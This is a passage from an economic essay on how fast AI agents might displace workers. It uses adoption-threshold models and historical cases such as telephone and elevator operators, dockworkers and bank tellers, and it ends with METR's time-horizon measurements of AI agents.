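Here t is the number of years since the middle workplace switched, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The middle 80% of thresholds lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, so capability takes 2.56s/v years to pass them all. This is also the occupation's 90–10 time. If s is 2, the 90–10 time is about ten years when capability rises by 0.5 units a year and about two and a half years when it rises by 2 units a year.

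Halving the spread has the same effect as doubling the speed of progress. At the steepest point, the occupation loses about 10% of its original jobs a year in the slow case and 40% in the fast one. Fast progress also leaves less warning. Job losses take about three years to grow from 2% to 10% in the slow case and nine months in the fast one.

A jump in capability would make the decline even faster. If one new model raised capability by two units just as the middle workplaces were about to switch, 34% of all workplaces would switch at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports little sign of such jumps in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter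 of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

That is good evidence of steady progress on separate tasks, but the success rate on a chain of tasks can rise much faster. If steps fail independently, a five-step chain succeeds 17% of the time when each step has a 70% success rate, and between 53% and 86% of the time when each step's rate is 88% to 97%.

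### Why some workplaces switch years before others

An insurer that keeps claims in three incompatible databases needs more capable AI, or more preparation, than one with a single modern system. Another may have a five-year contract with an outsourcing company, or operate where the law requires a person to review each refusal. These differences widen the spread of dates at which insurers automate.

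Firm size matters too. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, including a penalty for risk. AI's risks include unreliability, regulatory breaches and reputational damage. When the human and AI costs cross, the cheapest arrangement switches abruptly. Part of AI's cost is fixed, so its cost per use falls as the organisation uses the system more.

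Suppose handling an insurance claim costs $40 with a person and $10 with an AI agent, and adapting the agent to the firm costs $300,000 a year. The agent is then cheaper for insurers with more than 10,000 claims a year. If the risk of serious errors adds $20 per claim to the agent's cost, the break-even point rises to 30,000 claims. A ready-made agent that cost $30,000 a year to adapt would lower it to 3,000 claims, or 1,000 without the added cost of errors, and many small insurers could switch at about the same time as the large ones.

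Shared models also bring firms' changes closer together in time, because every firm that rents a model gets an improvement when the developer releases it. Competition has a similar effect. Once some insurers have cut their costs and prices, the others have to follow or lose customers, and an insurer that closes lays off its staff even if AI could never have worked with its old databases.

Firms' earlier choices can still lead them to adopt new technology at different times. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025) estimates from job postings that remote work led to a large increase in firms' later demand for generative AI skills. It also finds that firms more exposed to generative AI reduced their demand for remote workers after the release of ChatGPT. Job postings show which skills firms want, not which jobs they have automated, but the first finding suggests that firms with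 one kind of digital experience adopt the next technology sooner.

The spread probably also differs between occupations. Most travel agents work in one industry with similar systems, while bookkeepers work in almost every industry, so bookkeepers' thresholds are likely to be further apart.

### How far higher demand can save jobs

Job losses also depend on how much more customers buy when automation makes a product cheaper. Let a be the labour needed per unit of output, as a share of what it was before AI. If the price falls in proportion to a, and demand has a constant elasticity ε, sales grow in proportion to a^(−ε). Employment is labour per unit multiplied by sales:

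employment = a × a^(−ε) = a^(1−ε)

Employment therefore falls when ε is below 1 and rises when it is above 1, as in the ten-task job. If firms keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices, sales don't grow and employment falls to *a*, regardless of ε.

If ε is above 1, the formula implies that employment grows without limit as the need for labour approaches zero, but only because the product becomes free. In practice the AI has a cost per unit, c, measured as a share of the original price. Including it makes employment a/(a + c)^ε. The table starts with 100 workers and sets c at 10%.

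| Labour needed per unit | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no AI) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 65 | 83 | 108 | 139 |
| 20% | 37 | 67 | 122 | 222 |
| 10% | 22 | 50 | 112 | 250 |
| 5% | 13 | 33 | 86 | 222 |
| 1% | 3 | 9 | 27 | 83 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elastic demand can protect or even increase employment in a partly automated job, but not in one that no longer needs labour. It can also make the eventual fall steeper. With an elasticity of 2, employment in the occupation more than doubles, then falls to zero as the last 5% of the work is automated. Employment data alone would show a boom until shortly before the collapse.

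The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think software is on the safe side of this table. Mechanised farms needed far fewer workers because people eat a fairly fixed number of calories, but the amount of software has grown a millionfold. US programmer employment rose from near zero around 1950 to millions. Their forecast also depends on AI remaining a poor substitute for engineers.

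Better quality can raise demand, just as a lower price can. Gans points out that an improved service may attract people who previously went without it. Medical imaging may be an example. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. One leading hospital's growth is weak evidence about the whole profession, though, because a hospital that adopts AI well can attract patients from others.

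Insurance claims handlers have much less protection from job loss. Cheaper handling might encourage a few people to claim for small losses, but it doesn't make burst pipes or other damage more common. The number of handlers would therefore fall roughly in line with the labour needed per claim.

### Attrition, layoffs and recessions

An employer that needs fewer people doesn't have to dismiss anyone immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that AI acts through "slower hiring rather than increased separations". Layoffs damage morale, require severance pay and remove people who know how the organisation works, while ordinary turnover can shrink the workforce by the same amount within a few years. If 10% of the remaining staff leave each year, a hiring freeze cuts employment by 40% in about five years. At 20% turnover, it takes a little over two years. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford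 research institute, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects mainly in merged roles and avoided hiring.

Attrition can therefore turn a sudden reorganisation into a gradual fall in headcount, with most of the harm falling on people looking for their first job. But attrition works only for employers that stay in business, and a firm losing its customers to a much cheaper competitor can't wait five years for its staff to leave.

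Recessions can concentrate job losses that would otherwise be spread out. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all of the job losses in the long US decline of routine, middle-skill occupations occurred in economic downturns. Those jobs did not come back in the recoveries, which accounts for the slow return of total employment after recent recessions. A plausible reason for the timing of the losses is that reorganising disrupts production, which costs a firm less when sales are already low.

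In the slow case above, suppose workplaces put off reorganising for five years around the midpoint of the decline, and a recession then prompts them all to reorganise at once. Almost half the occupation's original jobs would disappear in that recession, even though AI took about ten years to pass the middle 80% of thresholds.

Researchers disagree about how much technology contributed to the historical pattern. Routine jobs are common in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in most recessions whether or not machines can do the work. The US data also cover only a few recessions. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Graetz and Michaels looked for the same effect in recoveries from 71 recessions across 17 countries. They found that industries with more routine work did not regain jobs more slowly after recent recessions, and concluded that technology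 was not causing jobless recoveries in developed countries outside the US. This weakens the technological explanation for slow recoveries, but it doesn't refute the finding that US routine jobs disappeared mostly in downturns. Postponed job losses from AI would be likely to appear in a recession, but their timing would not be reliable evidence that AI caused them.

Employers may also act too early. Narayanan and Kapoor report a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use. If many executives expect the same thing at once, layoffs can cluster before AI crosses any threshold. Some of those employers would probably have to rehire.

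### The AI Layoff Trap

Dismissed workers are also customers, so mass layoffs could reduce the sales of the firms that make them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask whether firms that see this coming would hold back. In their model, N identical firms each choose what share of their workforce to replace. A firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but the resulting loss of sales falls on the whole industry, so the firm bears only 1/N of it. The shares chosen are:

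competing firms: (saving − ℓ/N)/k

firms maximising joint profit: (saving − ℓ)/k

The saving is the wage minus the cost of AI. The industry loses ℓ in sales for each automated task, and k measures how quickly further automation becomes harder. The gap between the two choices is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of competing firms, N.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with AI that costs 30% of the wage, workers who spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers who recover 30% of their lost income. With a wage of 1, the saving is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. If k is 1, seven competing firms each replace 65% of their workers, although 35% would maximise their joint profit. As a result, they lose about three quarters of the profit they could have gained from AI. With very many firms, the share of workers replaced approaches 70%, twice the joint optimum, and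 profits end up no higher than before AI.

If automation never becomes harder (k = 0), seven identical firms keep all their workers while AI costs more than 95% of the wage and dismiss them all once it costs less. Treating the firms as identical assumes that the spread of their thresholds is zero, so they all switch together.

The incentive problem is real, but its size depends on doubtful assumptions. In the example, insurance workers spend half their income on insurance. If they spent a more realistic 3%, the gap would shrink from as much as 35 percentage points to about two. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs reduce spending in every industry, so a model of one industry understates the problem. But in their basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and no central bank responds to weak demand. Output also stays the same however much firms automate, so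 weaker spending lowers prices, and people who still have an income can buy the same goods for less.

Job loss is no faster in this model than in ordinary models of automation. With many competitors, each firm automates exactly as much as it would if it ignored the effect on demand, and most other models already assume that firms ignore it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a reason why foreseeing that effect would not slow firms down. They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rival firms lose because of it. They also show that firms would automate too little if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, because each firm would then capture only part of the extra spending.

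Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement on the scale their argument requires has not happened. They cite the payments company Block as a sign that firms are heading that way. Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and attributed the cuts to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that explanation. Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist who worked there saw "very limited gains in productivity". Narayanan and Kapoor also describe 3,000 job cuts at the software company Intuit in May 2026. Intuit's chief executive said the cuts targeted "coordination-heavy roles" and had nothing to do with AI, so the loss of coordination jobs isn't necessarily evidence that AI has learned to coordinate.

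### Would drop-in agents make adoption jump?

The largest disagreement about speed is over how long firms take to adopt AI that is already good enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. He argues that each stage has its own speed limits, so the economic effects would take decades. Electricity is the usual precedent. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920.

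In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to develop from chatbots into "drop-in remote worker replacements", which would join a firm much as a new remote employee does, using the same software and messages as other staff. He argued that firms struggle to get value from weaker AI because they have to redesign their workflows around it, whereas they could simply assign work to a drop-in agent. If that agent arrived before firms had finished integrating earlier systems, the economic value of AI could jump.

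To see when this matters, suppose in the threshold calculation that each workplace switches some time after AI becomes good enough for it. Suppose also that these delays are normally distributed with a standard deviation of d years and are independent of the thresholds. The middle 80% of switches are then spread over 2.56 × √((s/v)² + d²) years. The table again uses s = 2.

| Capability growth per year | No variation in delays | d = half a year | d = three years |
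|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 10.3 years | 10.3 years | 12.8 years |
| 2 units | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 8.1 years |

Delays in adoption have little effect on the pace of job loss if AI improves slowly, but they largely determine it if AI improves quickly. With d at three years, even instant progress could not bring the time below 7.7 years, so Narayanan and Kapoor can be right about the pace of job loss even if they are wrong about the pace of AI. Delays slow the decline only if they differ between firms. If every firm took exactly ten years to adopt, job losses would start ten years later but then proceed as quickly as they would have without the delay.

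A drop-in agent could shorten the delays and clear a backlog of workplaces that haven't yet reorganised around AI. Suppose AI is already good enough for 60% of workplaces but only 15% have reorganised. If integration suddenly became easy, the other 45% could switch within a short time.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, agrees that firms would adopt truly human-like AI very quickly, and dismisses as "cope" the explanation that adoption is slow because new technology takes time to spread. An AI worker could read a company's messages and documents in minutes, and a firm could avoid the risk of a bad hire by copying one that had already proved itself. Patel infers from slow adoption that AI still lacks important abilities, above all learning on the job. But he expects that ability to arrive in stages, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away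 and rival developers copying each advance. On this view, adoption would closely follow improvements in AI's abilities, but would not necessarily be sudden.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay on software engineers gives a different reason for slow effects. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has shortened the execution. They cite research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Because software has few regulatory barriers and has adopted AI unusually fast, they reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches some level of capability.

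The gap between code and releases is strong evidence that writing code was not the main bottleneck, but weaker evidence that people will keep doing the deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor say that limits on AI's capabilities are not why those parts have resisted automation, yet one of their reasons for keeping people in charge of delivery is that today's AI is too unreliable. Better agents could remove that reason. Their other reason is that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and policy. Societies may not choose to do so, and accountability may require far fewer people than the work does now.

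The comparison with a new employee also has limits, because a new hire usually joins colleagues who can explain which records are wrong and which customers need special treatment. A firm that replaced a whole department at once would lose the people best able to teach the agents, so it would have a good reason to keep some staff for a while, even if the agents could start work on their first day. That reason would weaken as agents learned the work and vendors applied general lessons from one firm to the next, so later firms could switch faster than the first ones.

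## What happened when earlier machines took over connected tasks

AI agents have not been in use long enough to show whether different workplaces replace people at about the same time or years apart, or what happens to those people afterwards. Earlier machines give some idea, because they took over several jobs that consisted largely of connecting other people or tasks. Once a machine was ready at one site, it could replace most of the staff there almost at once, but the same occupations usually took decades to shrink nationwide.

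### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

In the early 1900s, telephone operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. In a large city, one operator took the caller's request and usually passed it to a second, who rang the other line. The first operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the billing ticket. Operators therefore coordinated callers with each other and with the rest of the telephone company.

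Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and later versions let people connect their own local calls by turning a dial. AT&T, which ran most of the US network through regional companies, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in June 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why such a narrow task took nearly 90 years to automate. One reason is that early machines were no cheaper or better than operators. AT&T had also designed its telephones, directories, prices and billing around operators, so it could not change the switching without changing much of the business. For example, callers asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only digits, so AT&T matched letters to the digits. It also had to teach customers to dial,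 persuade regulators and hire people to maintain the machines.

In their model, each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines a task of its own with call switching. Its cost is:

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (number of the two tasks automated) − β if both tasks use the same technology

α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of having them fit together. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when people do both tasks, 0.90 when a machine does only the switching, and 0.65 when machines do both. Automating the switching alone would raise costs even if the machine were free, while automating both tasks would cut them by nearly a quarter. A firm in this position automates neither task for a long time, then automates both at once.

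When AT&T automated an exchange, it moved the operators' billing and call monitoring to other workers without much trouble. By that measure, the operator's job was a weak bundle of tasks, but it still lasted for decades because the rest of the company depended on it. A weak bundle is therefore not enough to predict quick job loss.

Once AT&T knew how to mechanise an exchange, the size of the local market largely determined when it did so. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 2,000 subscribers has about 2 million. A city with 45,000 has 22 times as many subscribers but about 500 times as many possible connections, or about a billion. Manual switching became very expensive in cities but remained adequate in small towns. By 1940, AT&T and the independent companies had at least partly mechanised 98% of the 50 largest cities in the researchers' sample,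 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

Competition alone would probably not have made automation quick. Thousands of independent US companies entered the telephone market after AT&T's patents expired in 1894, but only a handful adopted mechanical switching over the next two decades. Feigenbaum and Gross also argue against blaming the delay on monopoly. They say regulation encouraged AT&T to invest in equipment, because it could use the investment to justify higher prices. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991. This comparison is weaker evidence, because state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries and also faced little competition.

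### What dialling did to the operators

In a second study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross measured what happened to jobs when a city switched. They dated the changeovers using AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and combined the dates with complete US census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. Cities of this size usually converted all their telephones at once. The study compares changes in the cities that switched with changes in similar-sized cities that had not.

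Preparing an exchange took two to three years, but moving the wires from the switchboard to the machine took a few minutes. The number of young women working as operators in the city then fell by 50% to 80%. Estimates for two-year intervals show the drop starting immediately. The companies kept some operators, often older and more experienced ones, for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies.

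Conversion dates varied widely even between similar cities. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939, and Worcester, which was slightly larger, switched in June 1930. Regional managers decided when to convert each exchange, and some of the variation seems to have come only from their decisions. This variation is an example of the spread of thresholds, and it had a large effect on the national figures.

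| Census year | Share of AT&T's telephones on dial | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | None | 73,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | Almost none | 134,600 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 60% | 152,700 | 41,200 |

During the 1920s, AT&T put nearly a third of its telephones on dial, and the number of operators in the industry rose by 35%. During the 1930s it converted another 28%, and the number fell by only 16%. The fall was about 5% if switchboard operators at hotels, hospitals and other firms are included. Growth in telephone use hid most of the local losses, so the occupation appeared to be thriving in the national count before 1930.

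That growth did not come from lower prices, since telephone companies often raised their rates when they introduced dialling. AT&T automated because the network was growing and operators were becoming a bottleneck, so growth was more a cause of automation than a result. The usual argument that automation saves jobs by making a product cheaper does not apply here.

High turnover made the local losses easier to absorb. Operator turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to AT&T memos. At 40%, an exchange that stopped hiring permanent staff would lose 64% of its operators in two years and 78% in three, about the reduction that dialling required. The company could fill the gap with temporary operators until the switch to dialling. In an occupation with 10% annual turnover, only 19% to 27% of the staff would have left in the same two to three years.

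Even so, some operators were badly affected. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogists' family trees to follow women from one census to the next, including those who changed their names when they married. They compared operators with working neighbours of similar age and family circumstances. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators in the telephone industry, a reduction of about a third. Those aged 26 or over at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who were still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5% less, on average, than those of operators in cities that had not switched.

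An official survey from 1933 followed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year later, telephone companies had re-employed 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before. The sample is tiny, but it shows some of the hardship that comparing censuses ten years apart can miss.

Young women who reached working age after the switch seem to have done much better. Their employment rate did not measurably change. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by about 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by about 0.8. Much of the secretarial growth was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

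The estimated change in young women's employment rate was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. Dialling removed operator jobs for only about 0.7% of all young women in the group studied, so the study might not have detected a fall in employment even if none of the women who would have become operators had found other work. The growth in secretarial and restaurant jobs is better evidence that these women did find other work. The recovery also depended on the wider economy. Employment fell after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

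Telephone companies also still needed coordination after the switch to dialling. Local employment in the industry fell by about 30%, but the number of managers and quality-control staff grew slightly from a low base, and each manager supervised fewer people. Operators had sat in rows under one supervisor, and the work that replaced theirs was harder to oversee that way.

*Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (Conversable Economist, 2020) recounts that in 1964 the writer Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the relative decline of the telephone operator's occupation might be nearly over. She listed the calls that no foreseeable machine could handle completely, including credit-card calls, conference calls and calls from coin boxes. Her list was a reasonable description of what machines could not do at the time, but later machines handled all of these calls.

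### Elevators that ran themselves

The history of elevator operators best fits the claim that coordination keeps people employed. Early operators controlled the car's speed, stopped it level with the floor and opened the doors. In large buildings, they also had to coordinate with each other and a lobby dispatcher so that several cars did not answer the same call or crowd together on one floor.

Accounts differ on when the first operatorless elevator appeared. The Health Care Blog quotes an engineer, Stephen Nichols, who dates buttons to 1892, electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950. But Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes operatorless elevators in private houses and small apartment buildings in the 1890s and 1900s. Both accounts can be right if the 1950 date refers to large, busy buildings.

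One Elevator World article explains why early push-button elevators did not spread further. An early design could carry only one passenger, or one group travelling together, at a time. This was fine for a family house but would have been impractical in an office building at nine in the morning, with people on every floor pressing buttons.

In 1950, Otis installed its first Autotronic elevator system in the 11-storey Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. A building in New Orleans got the system a few months later. According to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011), the New Orleans system ran the elevators as a group, so when one car left the ground floor, another came down from the top to replace it. Otis had applied for its first push-button patent in 1892, so 58 years passed between a button that could call one car and a system that could manage several without staff.

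Coordination was not the only change. Automatic doors had arrived just two years before, and until then buildings could hardly do without operators, because somebody had to close the doors. Operators also stayed on partly because they made passengers feel secure, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* goes further and attributes the delay to the public's discomfort with riding alone.

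The New York figures suggest that passengers' discomfort was not the main obstacle to replacing elevator operators. Realtime1960s, which retells news from that decade, reports a union president's estimate that the city had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. More than two thirds of the jobs had gone by then, even though some women still refused to board an empty car. The new doors and controls probably mattered more, but the evidence cannot separate the effect of the doors from that of the controls.

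If the union's numbers are right, employment fell by about 9% a year, close to the 10% benchmark for a decline without dismissals. That rate implies a 90–10 time of about 23 years. Each building could dismiss its operators as soon as the new system worked, but thousands of landlords had to decide to pay for it. The source of the estimate had an interest in drawing attention to the losses, and New York may not have been typical.

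An often-repeated statistic about elevator operators comes from *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016), which traces what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but Bessen attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Boarding-house keepers, for example, disappeared because demand fell, and telegraph operators disappeared because a different technology made the telegraph obsolete.

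Bessen's count shows that machines very seldom take over every task in an occupation, which is the condition the rival claim depends on. People tend to cite the count as evidence that automation rarely destroys occupations, but it includes only occupations that vanished completely. It does not include telephone operators, for example, and would not include an occupation that lost 90% of its jobs to machines but stayed in the census. It also separates automation from obsolescence, a distinction that matters little to a telegraph operator who lost a job.

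### Containers and the work between ship and shore

Before shipping containers, dockworkers loaded most general cargo piece by piece. They took crates and sacks off a truck, stored them in a shed, moved them to the ship and packed them in the hold. Other dockworkers reversed the process at the destination port. Much of the job consisted of handoffs, and clerks and foremen kept track of what had gone where.

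Suppose workers lift each carton in a load of 400 ten times: once at the factory, eight times at the two ports and once at the receiving warehouse. That makes 4,000 lifts. If the factory packs the cartons into a container, the only manual lifts left are at the factory and the warehouse, 800 in all. Manual handling falls by 80% overall and by 100% for the dockworkers. The container does this by making it unnecessary to stow individual cartons in a ship's hold, not by mechanizing that task.

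Modern container shipping is usually dated to April 1956, when the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. The full change took much longer because it needed special ships, cranes, and large areas of flat waterfront land. Feigenbaum and Gross give containers as another example of their argument. They say that loading cargo was routine, but so many other activities depended on it that replacing dockworkers with cranes required enormous investment elsewhere.

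The land requirement made the losses very uneven. Manhattan's narrow piers could not handle containers well, and shipping lines moved across the harbour to New Jersey. London's old docks closed one after another between 1967 and 1981, while trade moved to Tilbury, further down the Thames, and to other ports. Many dockworkers lost their jobs because ships went elsewhere, even though no machine had replaced them at their own dock. This resembles the case in which AI-only firms take customers from firms that employ people. Attrition does little to soften such losses.

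In some ports, unions slowed job losses and secured a share of the savings. On the US West Coast, a 1960 agreement gave employers much more freedom to mechanise. In return, employers paid into a fund that supported early retirement and protected the earnings of registered dockworkers. New York's dockworkers later accepted smaller work gangs in exchange for a guaranteed annual income. Where such guarantees applied, the amount of work fell faster than the number of registered dockworkers, so a count of those workers would understate how abrupt the change was.

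These agreements worked partly because a strike could close a port and partly because employers expected large savings. They mostly protected people who already had a place on the register. Young men who would have followed their fathers onto the docks got nothing from them and had to look for other work.

### Bank tellers and the value of a branch

Cash machines took over a central part of the bank teller's job, but the number of tellers grew. Bessen calculates that full-time-equivalent teller employment rose by 2.0% a year from 2000, after banks had widely installed cash machines, considerably faster than the labour force as a whole. Teller employment grew because cash machines made each branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches.

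Teller employment is the number of branches multiplied by the average number of tellers in each. If cash machines cut the tellers per branch by a third, banks need 50% more branches to keep total teller employment the same. Whether they open them depends on how many extra customers a new branch attracts and on what regulators allow. Banking deregulation had affected employment in earlier decades, so cheaper branches were probably not the only reason for the growth.

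Teller employment has since fallen, as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. Cash machines had automated a task inside the branch but had not replaced the branch. Tellers still handled unusual requests, sorted out problems, and referred customers to colleagues who sold loans. Banking apps let customers do many of these things without visiting a branch. Opening new branches had protected teller jobs, but once customers stop visiting, banks have no reason to open more, even if tellers are cheaper.

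This is a useful correction, because people usually end the cash-machine story around 2010. But what happened after that does not show that automating coordination caused the decline. Bank mergers and pressure on costs also closed branches, and much of what an app does is let customers do the same routine work themselves.

Nineteenth-century weaving had a longer version of the same boom. Bessen reports that machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers still rose, so output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Cloth had been so expensive that people wanted far more of it when the price fell. Few office services today seem likely to have that much unmet demand, though people in 1800 would not have predicted it for cloth either.

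### Travel agents and typesetters

Travel agents gained work when airlines computerised their reservations, but lost it once travellers could book online. Their employment has fallen by more than 60% since the dot-com peak, an average of nearly 4% a year. Some years were surely much worse, but over the whole period the decline was slow compared with that of New York's elevator operators.

Some of the travel agents who stayed joined luxury consortia, which offer upgrades and personalised itineraries, as Silicon Continent notes. Complicated trips still involve many bookings that have to fit together, and some customers will pay someone to coordinate them. It is unclear what happened to the agents who left.

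Typesetting is a less familiar case, but it more closely fits the idea that handoffs preserve jobs. Bessen describes how, before desktop publishing, a designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who produced a pasted-up version. The designer marked corrections and sent it back, sometimes repeatedly. Software let the designer make the changes on a screen, so it made sense for one person to do both jobs, and employment shifted from typesetters to graphic designers.

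The software let one of the two workers do the whole job, which removed the need for coordination rather than automating it. The occupation that lost out was the one whose skill the software could supply.

### Comparing the cases

| Occupation | Tasks automated first | What took over the coordination | Speed at one site | Speed over a wider area | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Connecting local calls | Dialling by callers and automatic switches | 50–80% of young operators, at once | US telephone industry: up 35% in the 1920s, down 16% in the 1930s | Older operators lost jobs and pay; later cohorts found other work |
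| Elevator operators | Stopping at floors, then doors | Automatic control of several cars | As soon as a building converted | New York: down about 71% in 13 years | Little known |
| Dockworkers | Lifting cargo | Sealed containers, which removed most handoffs | Whole docks closed when ships moved | Spread over decades | Some had guaranteed incomes or early retirement |
| Bank tellers | Handling cash | Online and mobile banking, in part | Small changes, then branch closures | US: up 2% a year after 2000, later down | Little known |
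| Travel agents | Searching and ticketing | Online booking by customers | Varied | US: down over 60% in about 25 years | Pay rose for those who stayed |

In four of the five cases, customers took over part of the coordination. Callers dial, passengers press buttons, and bank customers and travellers fill in forms. Bessen does not count such self-service as automation, because it may only move work from employees to customers. By that rule, dialling and even the push-button elevator may not count, since users now do something an employee once did. The distinction matters for AI because self-service stops where customers find it too much trouble, and an agent that fills in the forms itself would remove that limit.

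The cases support part of the rival claim. Jobs survived the automation of single tasks, sometimes for half a century, then disappeared quickly from a site when a machine could also handle the connections between tasks. The cases give much less support to the idea that a whole occupation disappears quickly. None of these occupations collapsed nationwide within two or three years. The fastest decline over a wider area, among New York's elevator operators, was slow enough that normal turnover could have accounted for most of it.

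A handful of cases cannot establish how common these outcomes are. Historians write about telephone operators because the machine so clearly replaced them, and economists write about bank tellers because the result was surprising. Bessen provides a partial check using data on detailed US occupations since 1980. Employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of use. After allowing for jobs lost in other occupations in the same industry, the net gain was only 0.45% a year. These are associations, and they almost entirely concern partial automation, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a job's last task is automated.

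The period also matters, because the growth in teller jobs and much of the fall in travel agents happened between 1990 and 2017, which Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found were the most stable years in the US labour market for nearly 150 years. They attribute earlier upheavals to general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which enabled the mechanisation of farming. Even the decline in farm employment was slow. Agriculture employed 40% of American workers at the start of the twentieth century and employs less than 2% today, so its share fell by an average of about 2.5% a year.

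All these changes were slow partly because they required physical equipment. AT&T had to build and install each exchange, landlords had to refit each elevator, and ports had to buy cranes. Firms can rent an AI agent that already exists, so any remaining delays would come mainly from reorganising work, as they did in AT&T's first three decades of hesitation. If those delays are short, the historical pace is a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI agents.

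The recovery of later workers may be an even poorer guide to the effects of AI agents. Dial exchanges could connect calls but could not type letters or wait tables, so young women who would have become operators could become secretaries or waitresses instead. An AI agent that could take over the operator's job could probably do much of the secretary's too. Waitressing would be safer, at least until robots improved, but it paid less than secretarial work.

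## How much long and varied work AI agents can finish alone

AI agents can replace most of the staff at a site, as dial telephone exchanges did, only if they can finish the work without constant help. Researchers test this with tasks that range from a few seconds of programming to a simulated year of running a shop. The best agents of 2026 answer almost every question on some very hard exams, but clients would still reject most of their freelance projects.

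### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

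METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. They leave out the earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and colleagues that most real work depends on. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work.

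OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

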